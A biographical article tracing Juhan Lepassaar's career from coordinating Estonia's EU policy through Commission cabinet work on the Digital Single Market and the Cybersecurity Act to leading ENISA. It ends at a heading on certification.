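# Juhan Lepassaar: from Estonian EU policy to head of the EU's cybersecurity agency

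## Coordinating Estonia's EU policy, 2000–2013

Juhan Lepassaar is an Estonian official who has led ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, since 16 October 2019. Before that he spent about a decade coordinating Estonia's EU policy, then six years on the personal staff of two Estonian members of the European Commission.

The European Commission, the EU's executive in Brussels, usually drafts proposals for EU laws. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the elected European Parliament then amend and adopt them. National governments put most of these laws into practice with help from specialised agencies such as ENISA, which was founded in 2004 and is now based in Athens. In its October 2019 notice *The EU Agency for Cybersecurity welcomes its new Executive Director*, ENISA described its work as support for incident reporting, national cybersecurity strategies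 and exercises. The 2019 Cybersecurity Act made the agency permanent, gave it a larger role in handling cyber crises and added the task of preparing EU schemes for certifying the security of products and services.

Lepassaar took a bachelor's degree in political science at the University of Tartu and a master's in contemporary European politics at the University of Sussex. ENISA's *Curriculum Vitae* for him then lists three posts at the Government Office in Tallinn, which supports the government and the prime minister. From 2003 to 2006 he was an adviser in its EU Secretariat, which coordinates Estonia's positions on EU matters. He was deputy director for EU affairs from 2006 to 2008, then director for EU affairs and EU adviser to Prime Minister Andrus Ansip from 2008 to 2013. He worked for Ansip again when Ansip was a vice-president of the European Commission.

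SXSW's *Juhan Lepassaar*, a speaker profile written while he was still at the Commission, gives an earlier start date than his one-page CV. It says he worked on EU policy at the Government Office "in different roles" from 2000. The dates could both be right, since the CV may omit a junior or part-time job. If he did start in 2000, he was working on EU policy before he had finished his first degree and about four years before Estonia joined the EU in May 2004. The profile also lists studies in interior design and architecture, which the CV does not, and a member of the European Parliament later asked him about his training.

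### From a Commission proposal to an Estonian position

*Täitevvõimu roll Euroopa Liidu otsustusprotsessis* ("The executive's role in EU decision-making"), which Kasemets wrote for the Estonian parliament's journal in 2004, describes the system around the time of accession, when Lepassaar was an adviser. Kasemets was then strategy director at the Government Office. In the same year he reviewed Kungla's *Huvigrupid Euroopa Liidus* (2004), a Tartu study of interest groups, as head of the EU Secretariat, the unit where Lepassaar worked. The Government Office's current instructions, Riigikantselei's *Euroopa Liidu asjade menetlemise juhised* (2024), give the deadlines and finer rules. They date from twenty years later, but the basic structure is the same.

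When the Commission sends out a draft directive, a law that each country must write into its own statutes, the Government Office registers it and opens a file in an online system that all ministries share. The Coordination Council, a committee of the ministries, proposes which ministry should lead, which others should contribute, and by when. The lead ministry drafts Estonia's position. It must work out what the directive would change in Estonian law, what it would cost and who would pay, and consult the interest groups concerned while the other ministries comment.

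The draft position then goes to the Coordination Council, where ministries are supposed to settle their disagreements, normally within five weeks of the proposal's publication in all EU languages. The EU Secretariat organises the meetings, mediates when ministries cannot agree, and monitors whether Estonia carries out EU law on time. If the position needs to go to the government, it should get there by the end of the sixth week. This step is required if the directive would change Estonian statute or have a significant economic, social or budgetary effect, or if a minister asks for a discussion. It is not required if the government has already taken a view on the question. The government passes its position to the parliament, the Riigikogu, and Kasemets described the opinions of the parliament's committees as binding on Estonia's representatives.

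In theory, the negotiators in Brussels start work only after that. Officials from the ministries and attachés from Estonia's permanent representation argue the country's case in a Council working group. Unresolved issues go to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, and then to the ministers if Coreper cannot settle them. Under the current rules, if Estonia plans to vote against or abstain, the matter normally returns to the government first. After the ministers meet, the Coordination Council gets a report on whether the outcome matched what Estonia wanted.

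Positions had to be ready early because most questions are settled at the lowest level. Kasemets estimated that working groups settle 75–80% of questions, and by custom higher levels do not reopen what a lower level has agreed. A position that is ready only when the file reaches Coreper is therefore of little use. Kasemets also estimated that only about 10% of questions came before the Estonian government in session. He did not say how anyone arrived at these figures, but the case for preparing early would hold even if either were well off.

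A small state has more difficulty covering EU meetings than a large one because it has fewer people to send. Kasemets counted about 23,000 officials in Estonia's entire government administration, against 180,000 in the French ministry of economy and finance alone. The Council scheduled 985 working-group meetings for the last eight months of 2004. Estonia could not attend them all, let alone prepare well for each one, and Kasemets concluded that its only chance was to concentrate on the subjects that mattered. Choosing those subjects requires someone who knows the work of all the ministries, which is the main reason for having a central secretariat.

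Practice in 2004 lagged well behind the design, and Kasemets was fairly open about it. A November 2003 survey found that attachés posted in Brussels had attended 75.4% of working-group meetings, often without a specialist from Tallinn. Their instructions came from ministry officials who had never negotiated in the EU. Those officials tended to state Estonia's position too narrowly, to leave out the best and worst outcomes it could accept, and to know little about what other countries wanted. The government had seldom discussed proposals while they were still in a working group, although this was the system's main purpose. Kasemets nonetheless concluded that the executive was well prepared, which reads more like encouragement than a finding.

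The same article cites a 2001 bachelor's thesis from the University of Tartu by "Lepassaar, J.", with the English title *Effective Operating within the European Union: National Co-ordination of EU Affairs*. The author is almost certainly Juhan Lepassaar, because the initial, university, degree and subject all fit, and Kasemets led the unit that employed him. Kasemets drew one claim from the thesis, that countries with centralised coordination keep their EU commitments better than decentralised ones do. "Centralised" here means that a single unit, usually under the prime minister or the foreign minister, can resolve disputes between ministries instead of just passing papers among them.

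The claim is plausible, but the decentralised countries Kasemets named, Belgium, Germany and Austria, are all federations, where regional governments have to act before an EU law takes full effect. Late or patchy compliance there may be due as much to federalism as to how the national government organises its meetings. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for Estonia, a unitary state with one level of lawmaking. Still, a student who argued for central coordination in 2001 was running Estonia's central coordinating unit seven years later.

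### Director for EU affairs, 2008–2013

Riigikantselei, the Government Office, advertised the post in 2025 in a notice titled *Konkursiteade*. According to the notice, the director leads the EU Secretariat, chairs the Coordination Council, and advises the government and the prime minister, especially before meetings of the European Council, where the heads of government set the Union's direction. Lepassaar's two titles suggest that the job was much the same in his day.

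The clearest change under Lepassaar was in who gave Estonia's ambassadors their instructions. In 2004 the foreign ministry had coordinated the preparation of positions for Coreper. That committee meets as Coreper I, which deals mostly with the single market and sectors such as transport and the environment, and Coreper II, which handles foreign, financial and home affairs. The EU Secretariat took over the instructions for Coreper I in September 2008, the year Lepassaar became director, and those for Coreper II on 1 January 2012, leaving the foreign ministry only the common foreign and security policy. Riigikantselei (2012), in its yearbook for 2011, called the result a single central coordination centre. The whole Government Office had only 100 employees on the day of the second transfer, after shrinking by more than 44% in three years.

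Since 2004, Estonian governments have adopted framework documents that set their aims in the EU for several years at a time. The one adopted in 2011 covered 2011–2015. Under the present instructions, if a framework's principles already cover a new proposal, the position does not need to go to a government session, and negotiators can start from it at once. According to the yearbook, the 2011 framework differed from earlier ones in that the Government Office tied it more closely to the government's action programme, including the monitoring of its implementation, and consulted the public widely while drafting it.

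The yearbook discussed the framework alongside the debt crisis, then at its height, and the single market, where Estonia wanted fewer legal differences between countries and more freedom to sell services across borders. Estonia also hoped for an EU law on electronic signatures that would let people prove their identity online in another member state. Lepassaar's unit was therefore already dealing with the digital single market, which later became his main area of work in Brussels.

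The draft framework also had a chapter on cyber policy, and the Government Office commissioned the International Centre for Defence Studies, a Tallinn think tank, to discuss it with experts. The fifteen participants, who met on 14 October 2011, came from the defence, interior and justice ministries, the security police, the state information system authority, the volunteer Cyber Defence League and a few other organisations. Kaas (2011) wrote up the discussion in *Eelnõu „Eesti Euroopa Liidu poliitika 2011-2015“ küberpoliitika peatüki arutelu*.

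They started from the view that access to the internet is a basic right and that cybersecurity has value only as a means of protecting such freedoms. They therefore argued that Estonia should press for the protection of critical infrastructure, the systems on which essential services depend, and resist any approach that treats policing information as part of cybersecurity. One participant warned that debates about good and bad information, and about what the state should block, could end in censorship.

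The experts mostly approved of the draft itself. They liked its separate chapter on cyber policy, the link it made between cyber policy and EU foreign policy, and its call for common minimum rules on cyber offences and their penalties. They found the structure loose and the annex hard to connect to the main text, and noticed the draft left out net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike.

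Participants argued over two subjects. The first was cooperation between the national CERTs, the computer emergency response teams that deal with attacks as they happen. The experts agreed that this cooperation needed a formal EU framework, but feared that too much procedure would slow down teams that have to act quickly. The second was Estonia's domestic mechanism for coordinating cyber policy. Most participants thought it did not work, but they disagreed over whether to build a new one or restart the old one. Coordination was the client's own job, although the complaint concerned domestic cyber policy and not the EU system that Lepassaar ran. One participant added that Estonia had not put in enough money to match its international ambitions.

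Klen Jäärats, not Lepassaar, represented the Government Office in the discussions. Jäärats had been deputy director for EU affairs since 2010, according to Government Office of Estonia's *Klen Jäärats will continue as Director for EU Affairs at the Government Office* (2019), and so was Lepassaar's deputy. When ENISA welcomed Lepassaar in 2019, it said he first became involved in cybersecurity policy as director for EU affairs. The agency may well have meant the 2011 chapter, since his unit was handling the framework, but it is unclear how much of the chapter was his own work.

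The next change went to the Coordination Council itself. On 13 September 2012 the government gave it a second level. The existing committee carried on as the level for coordination, dealing with proposals as they arrived. Above it, or at any rate ahead of it in time, came a level for planning, which grew out of a working group on the EU's future. In its yearbook for 2012, Riigikantselei explained the purpose as a move from reacting to taking the initiative: Estonia should also work up ideas of its own and promote them, instead of only answering what the Commission sent. The government also ended the rule by which the committee's mandate lapsed whenever a new cabinet took office. (The yearbook dates the committee to 2005, yet Kasemets described it at work in 2004. Perhaps the government re-founded it on a new legal footing after accession.)

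This extends Kasemets's argument about timing to an earlier stage. If working groups settle most questions, whoever shaped the text before it reached them has already settled some. Accordingly, under the 2024 rules, ministries should form a position while the Commission is still publishing consultation papers if an EU plan could force a change in Estonian law or have a large effect at home. Those rules are still based on the government's order of September 2012, so the reform has outlasted Lepassaar's time in the post by more than a decade.

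It is hard to establish whether any of this won Estonia more in Brussels. The Government Office had listed the country's image and influence in the EU among its measures of success, but the yearbook for 2011 gives the baseline, target and result for that measure as undetermined. The Office did have domestic opinion polls. In 2011, 63% of residents rated Estonia's EU policy a success, and in November 2012, 51% thought the country was acting successfully in the EU. The questions may have differed, so the drop might not reflect a change in opinion. The polls are also weak evidence of influence in Brussels, because voters can hardly see what happens in a Council working group.

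Lepassaar's last large task, which he did not finish, was preparing for Estonia's first presidency of the Council of the EU, due in early 2018. Member states take turns chairing the Council's meetings for six months. On 24 May 2012 the government set up a commission to prepare for the presidency, chaired by the state secretary, who heads the Government Office. Its members included the director for EU affairs and the top civil servants of several ministries. They had until the end of 2013 to produce a plan, starting with staff, logistics and security, which take the longest to arrange. Staff was a known weakness. In 2002 training analysts had told the EU Secretariat that officials needed better language and negotiating skills. A later study by the think tank Praxis, *The analyse of the training needs of EU officials and politicians*, carried out before the presidency, found that the greatest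 needs were working English and presentation skills.

Estonia's turn to hold the presidency of the Council of the EU came early, in the second half of 2017, after Britain voted to leave the Union and gave up its own turn. By then Jäärats was in charge of EU affairs, having become director in 2014, the year after Lepassaar left to join the staff of Siim Kallas, Estonia's European commissioner.

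## In the European Commission, 2013–2019

Lepassaar moved to Brussels in 2013 to join the cabinet, or personal staff, of Siim Kallas. Kallas was transport commissioner from 2010 to 2014 and a vice-president of the Commission, according to *Siim Kallas*, a profile by the Tallinn think tank ICDS. Lepassaar stayed about a year, and it is unclear which files he handled.

Kallas and Ansip then tried to swap jobs. Ansip announced his resignation as prime minister on 23 February 2014, hoping to succeed Kallas in Brussels while Kallas returned to Estonia to lead the government (Hyndle-Hussein, 2014, *Estonia's Prime Minister Andrus Ansip resigns*). Kallas did not become prime minister again, but Ansip joined Jean-Claude Juncker's new Commission in November 2014 as vice-president for the Digital Single Market. He made Lepassaar, his former EU adviser, his head of cabinet.

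Commissioners used to bring most of their staff from home, which led to complaints that cabinets served national governments. *The Quiet Transformation of the EU Commission Cabinet System* (Bauer, Kassim and Connolly, 2023) describes how Romano Prodi, Commission president from 1999 to 2004, required each cabinet to include at least three nationalities and have a head from a different country than the commissioner. Lepassaar was an Estonian running an Estonian commissioner's cabinet, so later presidents must have relaxed the second rule or allowed exceptions. He had also spent years coordinating Estonia's positions, the sort of background that worried Prodi. It is unclear whether nationality made much difference in practice. One study reviewed in the article found that Prodi's rules had no visible effect on how cabinet members behaved, while another found that members no longer saw ties with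 the commissioner's home capital as an important task.

### What a head of cabinet does

The commissioners decide collectively, each with one vote, at a weekly meeting. Their cabinets settle as much as possible beforehand. Specialists from each cabinet go through the proposals first. The heads of cabinet then take up what is left at their own weekly meeting, which officials call the "Hebdo", and choose which points the commissioners will discuss. The European Commission (2019) set out this procedure in working methods issued five months after Lepassaar left. Under these working methods, participants should not reopen an issue that an earlier meeting has closed, which is similar to the custom in the Council.

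A head of cabinet also works with the department that drafts the commissioner's proposals. Under the 2019 rules, the head of cabinet meets the department's director-general every week and sends the department written instructions on the commissioner's behalf. The cabinet must stay out of the department's day-to-day management, which is the director-general's responsibility.

A head of cabinet also runs a small office that has to follow everything the Commission does. The European Commission's *Repartition des competences au sein du cabinet de M. Karmenu Vella* (2014) shows how the environment commissioner's staff divided this work. The head managed the cabinet, handled senior appointments and followed foreign affairs and the economy. Each of the others covered some of Vella's subjects and some of other commissioners', and most also followed a few countries. One member covered digital policy,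 transport, regional policy and development aid, and so would have been the first to look at a proposal from Ansip. *European Commissioner cabinet advisers*, a study based on a survey and interviews in 2015, found that most advisers in the Juncker Commission coordinated policy and acted as "political bodyguards", watching for trouble that could hurt their commissioner.

Ansip's cabinet had an additional job because Juncker had put the vice-presidents in charge of teams of other commissioners. According to Ivan (2017), in *The Juncker Commission past midterm*, a department needed approval from both its own commissioner and the responsible vice-president before starting on an initiative, and the vice-president also had to approve the finished proposal. This amounted to a veto, though vice-presidents rarely used it. Ivan counted fewer than fifty refusals across the Commission in more than two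 years, and several of those were really requests for a better draft.

Ansip had no digital department of his own, which weakened his position. The department for communications networks answered to Günther Oettinger, the commissioner for the digital economy, as the LSE Media Policy Project's *The European Commission's new digital agenda duo* noted in November 2014. Ansip could block a text but needed Oettinger's officials to write one, so his cabinet had to work through Oettinger's. In January 2017 Oettinger moved to the budget portfolio, and Ansip took over the digital one until Mariya Gabriel arrived in July. Lepassaar's cabinet therefore had its most direct control over the department while officials there were drafting the Cybersecurity Act.

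A head of cabinet does most of this work out of public view. UK Parliament's *Online Platforms and the EU Digital Single Market* (2015) lists Hanna Hinrikus and Jörgen Gren, but not Lepassaar, as the other witnesses when Ansip gave evidence to a House of Lords committee on 3 December 2015.

### The Digital Single Market

Ansip's argument for the programme was that people, goods, services and capital could already move freely between member states, but "in the digital world, this market does not exist", as he told Abbany (2015) in *'We have to create the Digital Single Market'*. The Commission published its strategy on 6 May 2015, announcing sixteen initiatives that covered online shopping and content, networks and platforms, and the growth of the data economy. Much of this was close to what Estonia had asked for in 2011.

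The best-known result was the end of roaming charges, the extra fees for using a mobile phone in another EU country. The previous Commission, not Ansip, had proposed this in 2013, and Regulation (EU) 2015/2120 set the date, 15 June 2017. To stop people from buying a cheap contract in one country and using it permanently in another, the Commission published a draft in September 2016 that guaranteed only 90 days of free roaming a year. It withdrew the draft within days after an outcry. The final rules have no such limit, but operators can add a surcharge if a customer mostly lives and uses the phone abroad. Parliament and the Council also had to cap what operators charge one another for carrying visitors' traffic, since an operator that paid more than it earned would have had to raise prices at home.

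Since 1 April 2018, Regulation (EU) 2017/1128, on portability, has let people use their paid film, music and sports subscriptions while travelling in the EU. Rights holders usually license such content country by country. The regulation treats travelling subscribers as if they were still at home, so the provider needs no new licence. It does not let anyone subscribe to a service from another country.

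Regulation (EU) 2018/302, on geo-blocking, targeted online shops and has applied since 3 December 2018. A shop may no longer turn customers away, or redirect them without consent, because of where they live. It does not have to deliver to their country, so a buyer may need to arrange transport. The law excludes films and television, and does not oblige sellers of e-books, music or games to serve customers abroad. These were among the products people most wanted to buy across borders, so exempting them was a large concession to the industries that sell rights by territory.

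The fourth law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1807, has applied since 28 May 2019. It bars governments from requiring companies to keep non-personal data, such as machine readings or accounts, in their country unless public security justifies it. Estonia had made the free movement of data a priority of its Council presidency, and the member states agreed on their negotiating position in December 2017.

The copyright directive caused the biggest fight. Parliament passed it in March 2019 by 348 votes to 274. It makes large platforms liable for protected works that users upload, unless the platforms have done their best to license or block them. Opponents argued that this would force platforms to filter everything users upload. Estonia abstained when the Council voted in April.

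EU leaders had promised to finish all the files in 2018. Luukas Ilves, speaking for the Estonian presidency, predicted in Connect Europe's *ThinkDigital interview* that "we will definitely make that target". But the copyright directive and the Cybersecurity Act slipped into 2019, and a regulation on the confidentiality of electronic communications, which the Commission had proposed in January 2017, never passed. Member states were still negotiating it in November 2019, when Petitjean interviewed Ansip about it in *Three questions to former Commissioner Andrus Ansip, now an MEP*. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

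### The Cybersecurity Act

ENISA had operated under temporary mandates since 2004. The first ran for five years, and the EU extended it twice before adopting a new regulation in 2013 that would expire on 19 June 2020. An agency that may close in a few years has trouble recruiting specialists, and governments have less reason to depend on it. ENISA was also small, with 84 staff and an annual budget of €11.25 million, according to the European Parliament's *European Network and Information Security Agency (ENISA)* (2017).

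The Commission had until June 2018 to evaluate ENISA, but it finished early and proposed a new law on 13 September 2017. Two cyberattacks earlier that year had strengthened the case for the law. In May the WannaCry ransomware disrupted British hospitals and French car plants, and soon afterwards NotPetya cost the Danish shipping company Maersk about €300 million. ICDS's *How to Advance European Cybersecurity?* (2018), an account from the Estonian presidency's side, describes WannaCry as the moment when Brussels could no longer ignore the economic damage.

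The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) would give ENISA a permanent mandate, with about 125 staff and roughly twice the budget, and create EU-wide certificates for the security of digital products and services. ICDS compared the certificates to the energy labels on washing machines, noting that buyers have no similar guide to whether a router or a camera is secure. Only the larger member states had the laboratories to issue credible certificates, and a company might have to pay for one in Germany and another in France.

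This was slightly oversimplified, because Germany and France already recognised each other's certificates under SOG-IS, an agreement among some member states. But SOG-IS covered only evaluations under an international standard, the Common Criteria, which are slow and expensive. Other national schemes remained separate, so many companies still faced the problem. ICDS worried instead that the EU would overregulate a field it was entering for the first time and hold back Estonian firms.

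Negotiations began under Estonia's presidency. On 22 December 2017, days before its term ended, the presidency circulated a revised text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), for officials to discuss in January. The member states agreed their position on 8 June 2018, under Bulgaria's presidency. Austria then negotiated with Parliament for the Council. Angelika Niebler, a German member, was in charge of the file in Parliament. There were five rounds of talks, which also included the Commission, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Regulation 2019/881 on ENISA and ICT Cybersecurity Certification*. The talks ended in a deal on 10 December.

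The governments and Parliament kept the permanent mandate and the outline of the certification system, but they changed who controls it:

- Manufacturers can assess their own products at the lowest level of security. The Council added this option, which makes certification cheaper for simple devices.
- At the highest level, a national authority issues the certificate or authorises another body to do so. The Commission had wanted to reserve certificates for public bodies only in justified cases. The change suited countries with strong security agencies of their own.
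- ENISA supports inquiries into serious incidents when a member state asks. Under the Commission's draft it could have carried out some inquiries itself.
- The Commission has to publish a rolling programme of the schemes it plans, and a new group of industry and other outside experts advises on it.

Certification remained voluntary unless another law required it. The Commission had to assess by the end of 2023 whether to make any of the schemes compulsory. The lawmakers also extended the system to processes, such as the way a company develops software, and changed the agency's proposed name from "EU Cybersecurity Agency" to "European Union Agency for Cybersecurity".

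The European Parliament (2019) adopted the agreed text on 12 March, by 586 votes to 44, and the Council followed on 9 April. The presidents of the two institutions signed it on 17 April. It took effect on 27 June, except for some provisions on national authorities and penalties, which took effect in 2021. ENISA's mandate now has no end date, though the Commission must evaluate the agency every five years and can propose changes, as it did in January 2026.

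The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/881 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), divides the work of creating a certification scheme between several bodies. The Commission usually starts the process by asking ENISA for a draft, known as a candidate scheme. A group of national authorities can also ask for one, but ENISA may refuse that request if it gives reasons and its Management Board agrees. ENISA then sets up a working group of experts for the scheme, consults the public and interested companies, and asks the national authorities for an opinion. It must take "utmost account" of their opinion but does not have to follow it. The Commission then decides whether to turn the draft into binding rules, in a procedure that gives member states a vote. Once an EU scheme is in force, national schemes covering the same products lapse.

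Each scheme can offer up to three levels of assurance. "Basic" means that a product should withstand common, known risks, and an assessor may only need to review the technical documents. "Substantial" covers attackers with limited skills and resources, and requires checking for publicly known flaws and testing the security functions. "High" covers skilled and well-funded attackers, and requires the assessor to try to break in. The level indicates how rigorously a product has been tested, and even a "high" certificate does not guarantee that it is secure.

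### Lepassaar's part in the Act

ENISA's official biography of Lepassaar, *The Executive Director*, says that as head of cabinet he "led and coordinated the preparations and negotiations of the Cybersecurity Act". When he took office in October 2019, the agency described him only as "a strong supporter" of cybersecurity policy. EU Cyber Direct's *Navigating Europe's Cybersecurity*, an interview with him from about 2021, says he was "involved" in the preparation and the legislative stages.

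The biography's claim is plausible for the preparation. Ansip had to approve the proposal at the start and at the end, he was directly responsible for the drafting department for half of 2017, and his instructions to it would normally have gone through Lepassaar. The claim is less convincing for the negotiations, because Niebler and the Council presidencies led them for the two institutions that had to agree. Lepassaar could at most have led the Commission's side, and even that is less certain because Gabriel had been the commissioner for the department since July 2017. No negotiator seems to have published an account that describes Lepassaar's role, and the ICDS article does not mention him. Most likely, he coordinated the file inside the Commission and the biography makes his role sound broader than it was.

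Lepassaar later told EU Cyber Direct that the Act had been "the right proposal in the right place at the right time", and that the permanent mandate and extra money had strengthened trust in ENISA and helped it recruit. He was running the agency by then, so his assessment was not neutral.

The press knew Lepassaar better for his work on 5G mobile networks. Lau, in *EU 5G policy official named to lead cybersecurity agency*, called him "a major figure" in drafting the EU's 5G policy and did not mention the Act. Governments were then arguing over whether to let the Chinese company Huawei supply the new networks. In March 2019 the Commission recommended that each member state assess the risks, as a first step towards a common assessment and a shared set of safeguards. That work was still under way when Lepassaar left Ansip's cabinet on 1 July 2019, the date given in The Baltic Times' *Estonia*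 (2019). Ansip took up a seat in the European Parliament the next day.

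## Appointment to ENISA, first term and renewal, 2019–2024

Udo Helmbrecht, a German official, had run ENISA since October 2009 and had to leave in October 2019. Ten years was the legal maximum, according to ENISA's *Vacancy : Executive Director of the European Union Network and Information Security Agency* (2018). The Commission advertised the post on 26 October 2018 and took applications until 27 November. Lepassaar must therefore have applied while he was still Ansip's head of cabinet and before negotiators agreed on the Cybersecurity Act on 10 December.

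ENISA's *Publication of a vacancy for the function of Executive Director* (2018) required candidates to have fifteen years of professional experience after their degree, including five in senior management and five in the agency's field. The Commission also wanted a thorough understanding of cybersecurity issues, but it considered experience of working or leading a team in cybersecurity only "an asset".

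That suited Lepassaar, a policy official who had run a government unit and a commissioner's cabinet. It was less clear that he had the required five years in the agency's field, since he had spent only four with Ansip when applications closed. The selectors presumably also counted some of his earlier work, which the requirement's loose wording allowed.

### The selection

A Commission panel screened the applications and interviewed the best candidates while a representative of ENISA's Management Board observed. The Commission's committee on senior appointments then held its own interviews, and outside recruitment consultants gave the candidates a full day of management tests. The remaining candidates went on to the commissioner or commissioners responsible. On 6 June 2019 the Commission chose a shortlist of three.

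Interviews followed on 4 July, and ENISA (2019) announced on 16 July that the board had selected Lepassaar. The Baltic Times, citing Estonia's Information System Authority, reported that he had won the required two-thirds majority in the first round, from a field of 80 candidates. The 80 must be the applicants, because the board could choose only from the Commission's list. The board had thirty votes at the time, one for each of the 28 member states and two for the Commission, so he needed twenty for a two-thirds majority.

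The Commission had thus shortlisted one of its own serving senior staff to run ENISA, and he had worked on the law that was making the agency larger and permanent. It had told applicants that it expected the agency's resources to "increase significantly" under the new mandate. The law did not give him a longer term, since the previous regulation already allowed five years and one extension of up to five more.

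Some features of the procedure limited the risk of favouritism. Outside consultants ran one stage, the member states held 28 of the 30 votes, and Lepassaar left the cabinet three days before the July interviews. Before starting work, a new director must also declare any interests that could compromise his independence, and the Act requires him to renew the declaration every year. But the commissioners who saw the candidates were Ansip's colleagues, and may have included Ansip himself. No one seems to have objected in public to Lepassaar's move from the cabinet to the agency.

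### The hearing in Parliament

Lepassaar answered questions from the European Parliament's industry committee on 3 September, as required before the board could appoint him. Parliament has no vote on the appointment, so it could not block a candidate, though a bad hearing could embarrass one.

Petitjean's *Candidate for position of Executive Director of ENISA, Juhan Lepassaar* lists Lepassaar's priorities for the agency. The first was the NIS Directive, the EU's first general cybersecurity law, which requires operators of essential services to secure their networks and report serious incidents. He also wanted ENISA to bring experts together, help countries cooperate, learn from incidents and promote e-health. He urged Parliament and the Council to pass a pending proposal for a European centre to coordinate cybersecurity research and investment. He saw the centre as an ally of ENISA rather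 than a rival.

Mikuláš Peksa, a Czech member from the Greens/EFA group, questioned Lepassaar's skills, pointing to a CV that listed training in interior design as well as political science, unlike ENISA's one-page version. Lepassaar replied that he had worked for Ansip on the Digital Single Market and for the Estonian Government Office. His answer covered his administrative experience rather than the expertise Peksa had asked about, but it fitted the job as the Commission had advertised it, and ENISA employs specialists for the technical work. The more serious risk with a non-specialist director is that he has to rely on his staff when they disagree about a technical question.

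Eurosmart, which represents makers of smart cards and other secure hardware, published a longer account, *Exchange of view with the Executive director candidate of ENISA*. According to it, Lepassaar warned that the agency's resources were limited and that it could not be "a lap dog of a particular member state". He thought certification should stay voluntary, as the Act provided, and promised a study of the threats to 5G networks based on the risk assessments that the member states had just made.

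He also defended European certification by citing a flaw that researchers had found in 2017 in the chips of some 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The flaw could in principle let an attacker work out a card's secret key. Lepassaar told the committee that the case showed why Europe needed a common scheme, to create trust and accountability between countries. The example is awkward because the chips had already passed an evaluation under the Common Criteria, on which ENISA was about to base its first scheme. A European scheme would not necessarily have found the flaw, but it could still have helped by making someone responsible for warning every country that used the chip.

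### Taking over the agency

The board formally appointed Lepassaar on 26 September. He sat in on Helmbrecht's last board meeting on 15 October 2019 and attended the next day as Executive Director. He called the handover exemplary, according to ENISA's *Minutes of a meeting of the Management Board* (2019).

ENISA's management board limits what the Executive Director can decide alone. Under the Cybersecurity Act (consolidated text on EUR-Lex), the director runs the agency day to day, drafts its work programme and budget, and can set up expert groups. But the board adopts the programme and the budget, each by a two-thirds majority, and decides the agency's internal organisation. The director attends board meetings without a vote. Most decisions in Lepassaar's first term were therefore proposals that he had to get through a board of national officials, which resembled his work in Tallinn.

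His plans for the first months focused mostly on how ENISA worked. He wanted to reconsider the balance between the quality and quantity of its reports, have panels of four to eight people review them, and involve governments and companies earlier in the drafting. He thought certification needed its own rules on transparency and integrity because the schemes would affect what companies could sell. He also told the board that he would not tolerate discrimination or harassment, and promised staff a regular dialogue with management.

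Board members welcomed this, but some warned that expectations were high, and there was a suggestion that ENISA should also work out what "not to do".

In 2019, however, the agency struggled to absorb its new resources. The larger budget arrived only after the Act took effect in June, so ENISA expected to carry a lot of unspent money into 2020. Some posts were also still vacant. Pay may have made recruitment harder, as the EU at the time paid its staff in Greece 79.9% of the standard salary to reflect local prices. In November, ENISA (2019) asked the board for more time to rework its programme because the planned outputs did not yet match the new mandate.

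Like all new staff, Lepassaar served a nine-month probation. The board chose Krzysztof Silicki, its Polish deputy chair, and Ken Ducatel of the Commission to assess him. He was confirmed in the post in 2020.

### Strategy, war and resources

In 2020 the board adopted a new strategy with seven objectives, including cooperation during large cyberattacks, trust in digital products and foresight about future threats. ENISA then reorganised. Most of its specialists had worked in a single core operations department, but from January 2021 the agency had separate units for policy, capacity building (mainly training and exercises), operational cooperation and certification, which correspond to the main tasks in the Act. This made it easier to see how many people worked on each task, and therefore what the agency would have to give up to take on another.

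Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave a more practical role to ENISA, which had mainly published advice and organised meetings. Governments feared that cyberattacks would spread to the EU, and the Commission gave the agency an extra €15 million that year for the Cybersecurity Support Action. The sum was larger than ENISA's annual budget when the Commission advertised Lepassaar's job. ENISA used the money to hire private security companies, which tested systems, ran exercises and helped organisations recover from attacks. It had to deliver these services in more than twenty countries, and the member states proposed who should receive them.

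In November 2023 ENISA also signed a working arrangement with two Ukrainian bodies, the National Cybersecurity Coordination Center and the state service for special communications. In December it signed another with CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Both covered training and sharing good practice and information about threats.

When the board selected Lepassaar in 2019, Lau asked whether he would depart from the caution of Helmbrecht, under whom ENISA avoided controversial subjects such as 5G security, election hacking and cyberwarfare. The arrangement with Ukraine suggests that he did, up to a point. But the director needs the Commission's prior approval and the board's authorisation to conclude such an arrangement, and it cannot create legal obligations for the EU or its members. The war had also changed what governments wanted from the agency, so Helmbrecht might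 well have done the same in 2023.

By then ENISA had more work than it could do. In June 2023 the board spent a day reviewing the agency's activities. According to the minutes (ENISA 2023), members were asked to identify the work they valued most and the work the agency might "de-prioritise". New EU laws had added tasks faster than the agency had gained staff. The revised NIS Directive of 2022, for example, requires ENISA to run a European database of vulnerabilities and to report every two years on the state of cybersecurity in the Union.

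By 2024 the agency had also grown to more than a hundred employees, from 83 in October 2018, and its budget had more than doubled. The complaint about resources is therefore hard to judge from the totals alone, and ENISA had an interest in making it. But the board's members, who represented the governments that would have to pay, took it seriously enough to discuss which tasks ENISA could drop.

The European Court of Auditors gave ENISA's 2023 accounts a clean opinion but made two critical observations. At a board meeting in November 2024, the agency said that an agreement it had signed with the Commission in December 2023 would give it the flexibility to address both (minutes in ENISA, 2025). This suggests that the problem was how and when ENISA could spend its money, perhaps on the Support Action, since EU agencies normally have to commit their funds within the year. On 11 April 2024, the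 European Parliament granted Lepassaar discharge for 2022, the Support Action's first year, formally approving how he had carried out the budget (Parltrack, *2022 discharge*).

Lepassaar reorganised the agency again in 2024 to align its units with the activities in the annual work programme. He told the board that 99% of the staff assignments had ended in agreement, and the staff committee's representative confirmed that the process had gone smoothly. But some employees said in that year's staff survey that they were unhappy with how ENISA assessed performance and managed careers, and Lepassaar proposed to revise the system.

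Lepassaar recruited Hans de Vries as chief cybersecurity and operations officer. De Vries, who joined in April 2024, had led the Dutch national cybersecurity centre for almost a decade and had sat on ENISA's board. His appointment partly addressed Peksa's concern, since the director now had a de facto deputy with long operational experience.

### The slow start of certification

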